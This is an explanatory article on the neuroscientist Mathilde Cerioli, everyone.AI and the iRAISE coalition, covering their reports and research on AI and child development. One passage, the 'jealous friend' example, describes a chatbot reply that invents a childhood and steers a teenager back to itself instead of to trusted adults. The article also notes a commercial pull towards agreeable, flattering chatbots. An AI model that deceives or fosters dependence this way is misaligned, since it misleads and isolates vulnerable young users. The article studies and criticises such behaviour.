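# Mathilde Cerioli's work at everyone.AI on child-centred AI

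## Mathilde Cerioli, everyone.AI and the coalition launched at the Paris summit

Mathilde Cerioli is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how artificial intelligence affects the way children think, learn and form relationships. She is chief scientist of everyone.AI, a nonprofit that studies and publicises AI's risks and benefits for children. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, everyone.AI launched a coalition on AI and children with the Paris Peace Forum, a platform where governments, companies and civil society work on international problems. Cerioli judges a children's AI product by whether it supports healthy development. She treats a chatbot's human-like manner as something its designers can adjust, and she argues that some behaviours should be off limits for users under 18.

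### Cerioli and her organisation

Cerioli has a master's degree in psychology and a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as attention, memory and language, according to *Mathilde Cerioli*, a short biography from Seton Hall Law. In 2024 she was also consulting for education-technology and games companies, according to French Morning's *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era*, a notice for one of her talks. She has published as Mathilde Neugnot-Cerioli, the name she used on everyone.AI's first report, also titled *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era* (Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty, 2024), which combined expert interviews with a review of scientific literature.

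everyone.AI's mission is to anticipate what AI could do to children's development, good and bad, and to educate people about it. Its age range runs from birth to 25. In Paris Peace Forum's *Beneficial AI for Children* (2025), the nonprofit gives the reason: the brain is still developing through those years, which leaves young people more vulnerable. (The coalition's founding text deals with under-18s, a narrower group.) everyone.AI advises regulators on rules, helps companies adapt or develop products, and trains parents and teachers, according to Benevity's *everyone.AI INC*, its entry on a platform for workplace donations. It therefore offers help to the same industry whose products it assesses.

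Cerioli leads everyone.AI's research. Anne-Sophie Seret, who came from sales and education technology, is executive director, and Gregory Renard, an AI specialist, is president of the board. Olga Muss Laurenty co-wrote the 2024 report. Céline Malvoisin, a speech therapist, was chief learning officer that year. According to TLC Lab, an academic research group, Nandini Asavari Bharadwaj has worked there more recently as a part-time researcher.

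Cerioli is very probably a cofounder as well. The OECD's speaker biography, *Mathilde Cerioli*, gives her that title, as did the moderator of the panel in OpenAI's *Youth Wellbeing in the Age of AI* (2026). The French Morning notice presents its speakers, Cerioli, Seret and Malvoisin, as the French cofounders, and The Org's directory entry, *Anne-Sophie Seret*, also lists Seret as a cofounder. Seton Hall's biography doesn't mention whether Cerioli is a cofounder, but nothing in it conflicts with the other sources.

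The nonprofit's legal seat is unclear. The OECD lists Cerioli under France. Benevity lists the organisation as "everyone.AI INC", with a suffix typical of American corporations, and the Paris Peace Forum's project page gives its location only as "International". Clara Chappaz, who became France's secretary of state for AI in September 2024, recalled on the OpenAI panel that she met the team in San Francisco just after her appointment and found that they were all French. everyone.AI is most likely an American nonprofit that French expatriates set up in California, but none of these listings gives a place of registration or a founding date. It was active by May 2024, when it published its first report.

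### Chatbots, companions and child-centred AI

Conversational AI refers to systems such as ChatGPT, commonly called chatbots, that answer in ordinary language. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty also include robots and voice assistants, which is sensible when the users are children, because a child who cannot yet read or type can still talk to a speaker or a toy.

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company builds as a friend, partner or confidant, or a general-purpose chatbot that a user turns into one, as when a teenager starts confiding in it. On the OpenAI panel in June 2026, Cerioli said that at least half of teenagers use AI for companionship "once in a while", to ask more personal questions. She named no survey, and an occasional personal question is a loose standard for companionship. Her main point was that habits had changed quickly. She recalled that two years earlier, parents and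 teachers worried mainly about cheating on homework, and surveys did not cover companionship.

Child-centred AI is AI that people design and govern around children's rights, needs and stage of development. The phrase owes much to UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, which published its *Policy Guidance on AI for Children* in 2021. As Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty summarise it, the guidance sets nine requirements:

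- support for children's development and well-being
- inclusion of children, and for them
- fairness and non-discrimination
- protection of data and privacy
- safety
- transparency, explainability and accountability
- knowledge of AI and children's rights among governments and businesses
- preparation of children for present and future AI
- an enabling environment for all of this

UNICEF has continued to use the term. *Advancing Child-Centered AI* (2025) is its account of a meeting in New York that June, where participants discussed how to design, govern and apply AI so that it benefits all children, especially the most vulnerable. This goes beyond product design, because a well-made tutoring program doesn't help a child without an internet connection, and a government can fail children through a system they never use themselves.

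Cerioli and Muss Laurenty welcomed the guidance but thought it too general to work from. Child development was one of its nine requirements, and they wanted something more concrete for product developers and policymakers. They also reported, from their discussions with experts, that protecting cognitive, social and emotional development had received less attention than other principles such as privacy, which already had dedicated laws on both sides of the Atlantic.

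### The launch of 10 February 2025

The coalition started in San Francisco, some weeks before it appeared in Paris. In an online invitation, *Call for Interest*, the nonprofit everyone.AI announced a first "production workshop" there for 10 December, in partnership with the French consulate and as an official partner event of the summit. It wanted governments, AI companies, product developers, NGOs and specialists in AI and child development to attend. The leading participants were to draft proposals for Paris containing only what they were prepared to follow themselves. This was a practical way to get large companies to sign up, but it also let the organisations that would have to follow the text help decide how demanding it was.

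The Paris Peace Forum (2025) announced the coalition on 10 February 2025, the first day of the two-day summit. The Forum and everyone.AI would lead it jointly, with the support of the French minister for international partnerships. The Forum set it three aims: to create guidelines that industry, governments and experts would share for AI products that children use, to push for long-term research on AI's effects on development, and to promote AI literacy among parents, educators and policymakers. AI literacy here means knowing enough about how the systems work to use them safely and with judgement.

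The Forum named these participants:

| Group | Participants at the launch |
|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Plug and Play, Vivendi, EvidenceB |
| Governments | France, Denmark, Norway, Chile, Mexico, Bulgaria, Senegal, Togo, Iceland |
| NGOs, foundations and research centres | 5Rights, Access to Knowledge for Development Center, AI4good, Children and Screens, Common Sense Media, e-Enfance, Edtech France, Fondation Enfance, Girl Effect, ICMEC, InnovateEDU, Joan Ganz Cooney Center, McGovern Foundation, NSPCC, Respect Zone, The Future Society, Tralalère, We Protect |
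| Individual experts | Mathilde Cerioli, Laurence Devillers, Florence Gsell, David Harris, Luc Julia, Sonia Livingstone, Gregory Renard, Stuart Russell |

UNICEF and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, were "closely associated" with the work but were not members. Three of the companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, develop some of the most widely used chatbots, so the coalition had access to products that children were already using. But no company whose main business is AI companions had joined, nor had the United States or China.

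Sources differ on the number of governments involved. The Paris Peace Forum listed nine at the launch, while the undated biography from Seton Hall Law describes the coalition as working with eleven. The difference may be because the Forum was still in talks with about a dozen other governments and companies in February. An unofficial copy of the home page of iRAISE, the coalition's current name, lists twelve, adding Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Uruguay.

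### What the Call to Action asks

The Paris Peace Forum publishes the coalition's founding document, a Call to Action, in full in *iRAISE (International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child)*. The Call to Action argues that the brains of people under 18 are changing rapidly and constantly learning from their surroundings, which makes young people both receptive to opportunity and vulnerable to outside influence. AI could widen access to education and adapt lessons to each child. But unchecked digital media could also disturb attention, motivation and critical thinking, and a chatbot that imitates human relationships could draw an immature user into an unhealthy attachment. Citing UNICEF, the Call to Action adds that children without access to AI risk falling behind, so keeping every child away from it is not a solution either.

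Several of the seven principles overlap with UNICEF's requirements on safety, privacy, inclusion, transparency, and the best interests of the child. The principle closest to Cerioli's field is "age-appropriate AI by design", under which developers should fit a product to a child's cognitive and emotional stage and distinguish early childhood from adolescence and the later teens. Another principle, family-inclusive design, calls for practical tools for caregivers and attention to children's own views.

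The Call then sets five objectives. Three correspond to the aims in the press release: shared guidelines, the use of scientific evidence with long-term studies, and education in AI. The other two concern how the coalition itself works: a standing network of experts who would advise through committees and consultations, and international collaboration across disciplines.

A company that joined agreed to take part in "continuous and structured dialogue" and to work towards guidelines that did not yet exist. The principles are "intended to inform" the design and use of AI systems, but they are not requirements. The Call contains no deadline, no product test that a member must pass, no duty to give researchers data, and no procedure for a member that ignores the principles. It rules out no particular feature for children. The guidelines are to put safety and well-being first "while allowing for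 equitable opportunities for all actors", and the privacy principle lets companies process children's data for product improvement, among other purposes. The Call ties the effort to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which already bound all nine governments but does not bind companies directly.

A company's name on the list is evidence that it was willing to talk and to associate itself publicly with a set of aims, but not that any chatbot changed in February 2025. Looser wording probably made the list longer, and a coalition that includes several major developers could at least ask them for more later.

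### Cerioli's part, and the new name

There is little public information about Cerioli's own role in the launch. The Paris Peace Forum named her among the experts but quoted Seret for everyone.AI. Seton Hall Law says Cerioli "contributed to the launch", and the OECD says she helped launch the alliance with the Forum. Neither credits her with writing the Call to Action, which names no author. The Call describes the young brain as open to influence and therefore at risk, much as her 2024 report does, and her research very likely contributed to it. Organising the coalition was a joint effort, and Chappaz also credited the Forum and France's diplomatic network.

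Cerioli and Seret gave a lecture in Paris during the summit. The French parenting podcast Génération Parents later broadcast it in *Intelligence artificielle*. They covered AI's effects on the developing brain, its uses and misuses in education, the reasons children grow attached to machines, and good habits for families. The podcast's description gives no day or venue, so the lecture may have been part of the official programme or one of the many events around it.

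The coalition began as the Beneficial AI for Children Coalition and later became iRAISE, the International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child. Only the name seems to have changed, since the Paris Peace Forum now presents the original Call to Action under the iRAISE heading, with the same founding participants and the same two organisations in charge. In 2026, Cerioli also used the new name for the body that began at the summit. She is now chief scientist of both iRAISE and everyone.AI, and Seret is iRAISE's chief program officer, according to WISE's speaker profile *Anne-Sophie Seret*.

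In July 2026, UNICEF and the governments of France and Spain launched a separate body with a similar purpose, the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (UNICEF, *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, 2026). By then, iRAISE's work included a report for the G7 group of large democracies on generative AI and child development, which Cerioli wrote with Daniel Hipp of the research nonprofit Children and Screens.

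## Healthy development as the test for children's AI

In both her report for the G7 and the one she published two years earlier, Cerioli judges children's AI by whether it helps or hinders the abilities a child is building at that age, such as language, attention, self-control and friendship. Privacy and harmful content still count, but a product can meet standards for both and fail this test. A homework app might collect no personal data and show nothing violent or sexual, yet leave a child worse at mathematics because it hands over the answers. The Paris Peace Forum similarly describes the coalition's work as a complement to existing efforts on online safety and data privacy.

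### The argument of the 2024 report

Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty argue for the test in four steps:

1. Experience shapes the developing brain.
2. For some skills there are periods when experience matters most.
3. AI is changing what children experience.
4. Adults should therefore anticipate its effects now, before long-term data exist.

Genes set the timetable for the nervous system's development, and experience influences how it develops. The young brain forms connections between neurons, prunes those it uses little, and insulates nerve fibres so that signals travel more efficiently. Some learning is experience-expectant, which means it relies on things almost every child encounters. Babies whose cataracts block clear visual input in their first months can have lasting problems with visual processing, even after treatment restores their sight. Experience-dependent learning comes from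 what a particular child does, such as playing an instrument, speaking a second language or training for a sport.

The authors expect AI to influence experience-dependent learning in particular, so the cataract example is a poor guide to the size of the risk. A child who learns less from a chatbot than from a teacher has not missed an experience the brain needs to develop normally. The cataract comparison is closer for babies, who rely on a responsive caregiver, if devices seriously reduce the attention that caregiver gives them.

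A sensitive period is a span of development in which the brain is especially ready to learn a given skill. The authors cite research in which children in orphanages who had not moved to a richer environment before the age of two had lower IQ scores than those who had. They also cite evidence that learning a second language becomes much harder after 17. Timing clearly matters in these cases, but the first involves severe deprivation, a much greater change than an hour a day with a chatbot, and the second involves a single skill. The authors give no comparable window for critical thinking or friendship.

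AI can reach children in three ways: adults pay them less attention while using it, children use tools designed for adults, and companies make tools for children. All three can cause displacement, in which time on a device replaces useful activities. How much a child loses depends on what the device replaces. A child loses little if talking to a chatbot replaces watching television, but much more if it replaces playing with friends.

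The case for acting early is that studies of children take years while products change in months, and researchers cannot ethically expose children to something they expect to be harmful. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty therefore present their predictions as hypotheses and recommend slow, incremental change. They acknowledge that adults have complained about the young since at least Horace, but argue that this technology is arriving unusually fast. That speed is a good reason to watch its effects closely, but it is not evidence of harm.

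Others have since made the same choice. *The Child Development Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Girouard and colleagues, 2026), a policy briefing from a child-development research society, draws on the experience of social media to argue for building mental-health protections before harms emerge. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called its study of AI in schools a "premortem" for the same reason. Its researchers went further than Cerioli and concluded that the risks currently outweigh the benefits, according to GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026). Acting early can also be a mistake, since a restriction might keep a useful reading aid from a child who needs it. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for safeguards with few downsides than for broad bans.

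### Entertainment, education and conversation

The 2024 report covers three areas of children's lives, and the authors see both benefits and risks in each.

In entertainment, AI selects videos and adjusts the difficulty of games. Preschoolers learn more words from programmes that pause for them to answer, and the authors cite studies in which a conversational AI character in a show improved learning. A game that tracks a player's skill could also provide scaffolding, which is help that supports a learner's effort without replacing it. But more appealing entertainment could take more time from sleep, exercise and outdoor play. Adolescents may find it especially hard to stop, because the brain's reward system matures before the regions that control impulses. Virtual reality can also create false memories. In one experiment, primary-school children watched their own avatars swim with orcas and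 later believed they had really done it.

For education, the authors hope for low-cost personal tutoring, immediate feedback and better support for children with disabilities. They worry that companies often measure the time a child spends in an app rather than what the child learns. Points and badges can increase that time while weakening the child's interest in the subject. In one study they cite, students on a course with game-like rewards lost motivation over time and had lower final exam scores than students on an ordinary course. Monitoring software also has a drawback, since six in ten American students said they were less inclined to express their true thoughts when they knew they were being watched.

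Conversational agents can answer some of the many questions that children aged three to six ask. The authors also report promising results from robots that teach social skills to autistic children, but they knew of no randomised trials with other children. They are concerned partly about children's trust in machines. Children over five tend to prefer information from a machine to information from a person, and may keep trusting the machine after it has been wrong. Preschoolers copy even the irrelevant actions of a humanoid robot. Children may also spend time with these systems instead of with people, and some become attached to the systems.

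The authors' proposals to governments concern users under 18, and include:

- a version of the risk ratings in the EU's AI Act adapted to children, since an application that is harmless for adults may not be for them
- committees from several disciplines to decide which AI agents suit which ages
- tests for digital products as strict as those for physical ones, including an assessment of developmental and psychological effects
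- a higher age threshold for rules on collecting minors' data, 15 instead of 13

They ask companies to turn parental controls on by default, limit addictive features, judge educational products by learning instead of engagement, and back claims of effectiveness with randomised trials. These are practical but incomplete ways to apply the test. The developmental assessment has no specified measures, pass mark or length of follow-up, so two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same toy.

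Someone also has to decide which abilities are worth protecting. The authors worry that children who use screens more will handle objects less and write less by hand. Part of their concern is that fine motor skills are linked to executive function, which includes self-control and working memory. A critic could reply that some old skills matter less than they did. Brain research can help show what a child would lose along with handwriting, but parents and schools still have to decide how much that loss matters.

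### Experts, television and the age of 25

Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty say they interviewed 15 experts in their abstract and 16 in their method section, while their appendix lists 14, plus two additional reviewers. Nine of the 14 come from AI, technology or product development, including Renard, the president of everyone.AI's board. The appendix lists the other five under child development, although one is a product design leader at the online-course company Udemy.

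The interview times are also inconsistent. The authors report an average of 105.4 minutes and a total of 14 hours and 3 minutes, but sixteen interviews of that length would take about 28 hours. Eight would match the total, so they may have interviewed people in pairs or doubled the average by mistake. The discrepancy does not undermine the studies they cite, but it leaves unclear how much interview material they had.

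They are open about other limits. They did not choose the experts at random, and their review was not systematic, meaning that they did not follow a fixed procedure designed to find all the relevant studies. They do include conflicting results. For example, action video games appear to improve visual attention but may also increase impulsivity. Even so, the report is better as a list of things to investigate than as an estimate of how likely each one is.

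A larger problem is that much of the evidence concerns television, phones and social media rather than AI. In one cited long-term study, each extra hour of television at age two was associated with 7% lower classroom engagement and 6% lower mathematics proficiency by fourth grade, when children are about nine or ten. This is a correlation, and families whose toddlers watch a lot of television may differ in other ways that affect schooling. Statistical adjustment can remove only some of those differences.

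Even if television caused the whole effect, AI might not have the same one. The authors say children under three learn little from video because they need someone to respond to what they do. A conversational system can do this, at least in part, so it might teach better than television, or it might hold a toddler's attention for longer and displace more time with parents. The television study cannot show which. The authors warn against judging immersive virtual reality by what researchers know about other screens, and the same caution should apply to chatbots.

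Some of the screen research applies better to AI. A teenager who chats until two in the morning loses sleep, and close-up viewing strains the eyes, in much the same way whatever is on the screen. Neither finding is much help in assessing a voice assistant or a talking toy used in the afternoon. Any product can displace other activities, but researchers would have to measure which ones.

The paper also states, without a citation, that the brain reaches full maturity only around 25. Its other evidence suggests a more complicated timeline. Connections in the auditory cortex peak at about three months and in the prefrontal cortex at about three years, the paper places the major adolescent changes between 12 and 20, and insulation of nerve fibres continues into early adulthood. Development extends well past childhood, but nothing changes suddenly at 25, and a student of 23 is not vulnerable in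 the way a child of four is. The figure is reasonable shorthand for a long process, but it doesn't help in deciding what a product should do for a particular user.

### Four age bands in the 2026 mapping

*Mapping of GenAI impacts on child development* (2026), the report for the G7 that Cerioli led and wrote with Hipp, deals with this problem by dividing childhood into stages. According to Children and Screens, France had asked researchers for evidence on minors and generative AI during its G7 presidency, and Cerioli and Hipp wrote the report in reply. The Paris Peace Forum calls it a "scientific contribution to the G7 discussions" in *Protecting Children in the Age of AI* (2026). The G7 did not adopt the report. Its digital ministers agreed their own principles on protecting children online, according to Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online*.

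Cerioli and Hipp use four age bands: 0–3, 3–6, 6–12 and 12–18 years. According to *What parents should know about generative AI and child development*, a summary for families from Active for Life, they ask which abilities a child is forming in each band and whether AI supports or replaces those abilities.

From birth to three, children form bonds with caregivers, learn their first words and coordinate their senses with their movements. AI mostly reaches them through adults who use sleep trackers, baby monitors and parenting assistants. These tools may help a parent respond to a baby, or they may draw the parent's attention away.

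Between the ages of three and six, children develop pretend play, learn to name emotions and begin to understand what other people think and feel. They are still working out what is real, so they readily believe that a fluent, expressive character has a mind. AI might support language and play when an adult guides the activity, but it can also make it harder for children to tell fiction from reality.

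Children aged six to twelve start to use AI themselves, for homework, games and creative projects. At this age, the design and default settings matter most. Features that make a tool convenient can also reduce children's effort, weaken their self-regulation and reduce the time they spend with other children.

The 12–18 band covers the years when, as the 2024 report explained, the brain's reward system develops ahead of self-control. Cerioli and Hipp see a risk for children of every age when AI becomes their main companion, authority or source of emotional support.

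Age bands make the test easier to use, because the same product can pass for a ten-year-old and fail for a four-year-old. A separate team, at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, used the bands 0–5, 6–11 and 12 and over in a March 2026 review in the journal *Pediatrics*, and likewise found that benefits and risks vary with age. Both teams draw lines at about six and twelve, roughly the ages at which many children start primary and secondary school, so their agreement may reflect how schools are organised as much as biology. Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*, reported that a Harvard resource drawing on 5,000 studies also links AI's effects on learning to a child's age and the skills involved.

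The mapping's subtitle refers to an "emerging scientific consensus on anticipated benefits and risks". The word "anticipated" is important because experts can agree on what they expect before anyone has measured it. Dozens of specialists endorsed the report, so its reasoning is credible to people in the field. But many of the figures that the Paris Peace Forum highlighted from it, such as the 66.5% of British 13- to 18-year-olds who used generative AI in 2025, measure use, not effects. UNICEF Innocenti (2026), the UN agency's research office, described the wider evidence on children and AI as "patchy" and said it lagged behind adoption.

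### A hard case: the AI tutor

Tutoring is a good case for the test because researchers can let students practise with AI, take it away and measure what the students can do alone.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this at a large high school in Turkey. They ran the experiment in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms across the ninth, tenth and eleventh grades, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, students practised topics that made up about 15% of the semester's mathematics curriculum. The researchers assigned whole classes at random to one of three conditions:

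- no AI, only textbooks and notes
- GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT
- GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with instructions to guide students and withhold direct answers

All the students then took an exam without AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such experiments, counts 839 students and gives these results:

| Condition | Exam score without AI, compared with the no-AI group |
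|---|---|
| GPT Base | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| GPT Tutor | 0.01 standard deviations lower |

A drop of 0.19 standard deviations would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. The GPT Base group's grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had AI, even though the group had solved more problems during practice. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch".

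This strongly supports Cerioli's distinction between scaffolding and substitution. A review of privacy and harmful content would have found no difference between the two chatbots, and practice scores would have made GPT Base look like a success. Only the exam without AI revealed the harm. But students who had used GPT Tutor did no better on that exam than those who had used textbooks and notes. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that GPT Tutor's safeguards reduced a loss but did not improve what students could do alone. The same paper also describes a university physics experiment in which a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes.

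The Turkish experiment covered one school, one subject and a model that is now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should help a student who wants an explanation. But their answers are also more reliable to copy, so the temptation to copy that caused the trouble in 2023 has probably not gone away.

The wider evidence is mixed. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), the Stanford AI Hub for Education's review of research relevant to schools. Of the 1,686 papers in their collection, 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect, mostly through random assignment. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 used a suitable design and 32 met the standard. A language model did the first round of screening, so the team may have missed some good studies. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026)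 reported that some uses looked more promising than others but almost all came with caveats.

A narrow set of careful studies is still more useful here than many weak ones. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 meta-analyses (papers that pool the results of many studies) of AI in education. The audit found that all 39 were positive and that the research had serious flaws.

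Walker and colleagues found that AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand material than when they used it to produce work, though neither use improved learning consistently. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. American high school students who used an interactive AI tool outperformed classmates who used a digital textbook, immediately and several days later. Other AI tutors and hint systems were no more effective than ordinary materials. Students often enjoyed AI more without learning more, which supports Cerioli's objection to judging educational products by engagement.

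Some of the results complicate her emphasis on design. American college students who used general-purpose chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI, even though the chatbots weren't built as tutors. The students' purpose and their skill at checking answers may matter as much as the product's restrictions. College students probably have more of that skill than twelve-year-olds, so the finding does not show that children would be fine with the same tools. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and only five tested student tools in American schools.

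None of this research follows students for long enough to judge their development. In the American studies where learning gains lasted, the follow-up tests came three days to a week later. Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether AI produces long-term gains, and little on how routine use of AI for learning affects students socially and emotionally. In a British classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked messages that an AI model drafted for mathematics students and approved most without edits. Its researchers recommended that future studies give each student one kind of support for several months and use outside standardised tests. Several months would be long enough to judge a mathematics tutor, but researchers would have to follow children for years to find out whether AI changes how they develop self-control or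 friendships.

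## Human-like behaviour as something designers can adjust

In the Turkish experiment, changing a chatbot's instructions was enough to prevent the drop in exam scores. Cerioli cites that experiment in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), where she extends the reasoning from homework to friendship and comfort. She argues that teenagers will respond socially to a chatbot whatever its developers intend, because people are used to treating anything that talks as a person. Companies can change how a model behaves, though not how adolescents develop.

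She therefore assesses how a system behaves and pays little attention to what the company calls it. A rule that covered only apps sold as companions would miss a general chatbot that a teenager confides in. The report covers 13- to 18-year-olds. The companies Cerioli consulted saw teenagers over 13 as the first priority, because 13 is often the minimum age to use these systems unsupervised.

### Anthropomorphism, parasocial relationships and emotional reliance

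Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Cerioli draws on an established psychological theory, which holds that people do this because they reason from what they know about other people, want to explain what is in front of them, and want company. A cue is a feature of a chatbot's reply that encourages anthropomorphism, such as the words "I'm sad". Many teenagers feel that a chatbot is someone even though they know it is not a person.

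A parasocial relationship is a bond that feels social to one party but is not returned by the other, like a fan's attachment to a television presenter. Unlike the presenter, a chatbot answers, but it has no friendship to offer. Emotional reliance is depending on a chatbot for comfort or approval in ways that may displace relationships with people.

Evidence that a chatbot seems human does not show that anyone depends on it. A boy who thanks a voice assistant has anthropomorphised it without forming a bond. A girl who looks forward to chatting with a favourite character has a parasocial relationship, which may do her no harm. If she starts telling the character instead of her friends when she is upset, because it is easier, she has begun to rely on it.

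### How teenagers use chatbots

About two-thirds of American teenagers use chatbots and about three in ten use them daily, according to the Pew Research Center survey that Cerioli cites. ChatGPT is the most widely used, at 59%, followed by Google's Gemini at 23%. In a British survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 by the online-safety charity Internet Matters, 64% had used a chatbot, mostly for schoolwork and information. Of the children surveyed, 35% said that using a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, as did 50% of those with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help.

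Figures for companionship are harder to interpret. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports that 72% of American teenagers have tried an AI companion and 52% use one regularly. The 72% figure is higher than Pew's for chatbots of every kind, so the two surveys cannot be counting the same thing. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) explain in *I am here for you* that the companion survey used a broad definition, which includes ChatGPT when a teenager talks to it about their day.

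### What friends teach

Cerioli's developmental argument starts with teenagers turning from their parents towards their peers. Friends disagree with them, embarrass them and sometimes reject them. When a joke falls flat or a friend takes offence, the outcome differs from what the teenager expected. Psychologists call this mismatch a prediction error, and it prompts the teenager to revise an assumption and act differently next time. Adolescence is a sensitive period for this kind of learning.

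A chatbot is available at any hour, replies at once and often agrees. A teenager who describes a quarrel to it may hear that they were right, and miss the correction a friend would have given. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of teenagers' online posts, identifies constant availability and a lack of perceived judgement as reasons chatbots matter emotionally to some teenagers. Cerioli is also concerned that companies that treat frequent use as a sign of quality have a commercial reason to make their chatbots agreeable.

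The research Cerioli cites on friction concerns peers and the adolescent brain. It is a prediction that chatbots will remove this friction, and it depends on chatbots replacing time with peers. A girl who chats to an AI in the evening and argues with her friends all day still gets plenty of correction. Some friction also isn't useful, since a bullied child may learn mainly to keep away from people. A chatbot could add useful friction by helping a shy boy rehearse a conversation he would otherwise avoid, a use Cerioli supports.

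### Company questions, expert interviews and the iRAISE Lab

Cerioli and her colleagues gathered material for about six months, starting with product and safety teams at AI companies. The teams asked how human a persona should be, how often a chatbot should remind users that it is not a person, whether it should limit the length of a session, and what it should do when a teenager mentions suicide. Cerioli then consulted 17 experts in fields ranging from adolescent relationships to online safety. She concluded that most of the companies' questions came down to where support ends and undue emotional influence begins.

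The iRAISE Lab was a two-day, in-person workshop for company teams, youth and child-safety organisations, and academics. After introductory talks, including one by Cerioli, small groups wrote and compared possible chatbot replies to realistic situations, such as a quarrel with a friend or a request for homework help. Using these comparisons, they agreed on seven guardrails and listed the questions they could not settle. A discussion at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025 covered how the approach might work across countries.

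Companies helped to shape the discussion, as they had at the coalition's first workshop in San Francisco, this time by supplying the questions. The report omits the names of the companies consulted at the start, the number of people at the Lab, and the level of agreement that counted as consensus. Cerioli acknowledges that young people do not yet have a fixed role in the method or the decisions.

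### The cues and their intensity

Participants at the Lab used a draft taxonomy with three groups:

- **Anthropomorphic cues** suggest an inner life or human traits, as when a chatbot produces "I want to help" or describes a physical sensation.
- **Relational cues** give the chatbot a place in the teenager's social life. They include talk of friendship or exclusivity, an invented past, and anything that keeps the conversation between the two of them.
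- **Feedback dynamics** are the ways a chatbot handles disagreement, judgement and approval. It can help a teenager think or simply reward them with praise.

The third group proved too broad. A kind tone, agreement, flattery and scaffolding can all look supportive, but they affect a teenager who is in the wrong differently. After the Lab, the team settled on the three groups of cues in Cerioli's abstract for the Paris Peace Forum. Anthropomorphic cues now cover signals of personhood, interactional cues cover how the chatbot behaves in the moment, and relational cues explicitly present the exchange as a relationship.

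Raters are meant to place each cue on a scale from low to high intensity. For emotional language, the scale might run from "that sounds difficult" to "it breaks my heart to see you like this". A company could then reduce one cue without changing the others, or check whether a new model was more intimate than the last. But two raters need to know where "medium" begins if they are to agree, and Cerioli left the full definitions and the rating method to a later publication, the Emotional Reliance framework.

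### The jealous friend

In one of the Lab's examples, a teenager tells a chatbot about a fight with a best friend, who gets jealous when the teenager talks to other friends. Cerioli gives two replies, which she presents as the same advice with different levels of emotional pull. The table sorts the contents of each reply using the draft taxonomy.

| Element | Lower-intensity reply | Higher-intensity reply |
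|---|---|---|
| Emotional language (anthropomorphic) | None | "I'm really sorry, that hurts" |
| Invented past (relational) | None | A claim to have gone through jealousy in friendships "at your age" |
| Place in the teenager's life (relational) | None | "I'm here with you" |
| How to start | Talk when both are calm, and describe what happened without blaming | Talk when both are calm |
| Suggested words to the friend | The same in both | The same in both |
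| If it keeps happening | Set a clear boundary | Set a clear boundary |
| Where to turn next | A trusted adult, if the teenager feels stuck | Back to the chatbot, to report what the friend said and plan a reply |

Participants consistently saw the second reply as riskier. Cerioli concludes that risk can rise while the advice stays sound, and writes that both replies direct the teenager to trusted support if necessary. As printed, however, only the first reply does this, and the second also leaves out the suggestion to avoid blame.

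The second reply doesn't mention an adult, which undermines the comparison. Someone who judged that reply riskier might have been reacting to its warmth, its false claim to a childhood, or the way it sends a troubled teenager back only to the chatbot. Cerioli could answer that steering a user away from other people is a relational cue, as it is in her draft taxonomy. But then the replies differ in advice as well as style, so the example doesn't show the effect of style alone.

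A better test would compare warm and plain replies, each with and without the referral to an adult. If raters still worried about the warm reply that included the referral, the warmth would be the likely cause. The invented childhood should be tested separately, because it is a lie and would be objectionable even if it had no effect on development. The example also barely tests feedback dynamics, since neither reply flatters the teenager or takes sides against the friend.

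### Evidence on perception and attachment

Cerioli cites three studies that appeared around the same time as her own work or later. They provide good evidence that designers can adjust human-like behaviour, and some evidence that doing so affects attachment.

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured 14 human-like behaviours, including claims to have a body, expressions of feeling, and empathy towards the user. They tested four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Another model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of them. Three judge models labelled the replies for 13 of the behaviours, and the researchers measured the other by counting first-person pronouns. The four models showed similar patterns of behaviour, and relationship-building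 was the most common category. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship.

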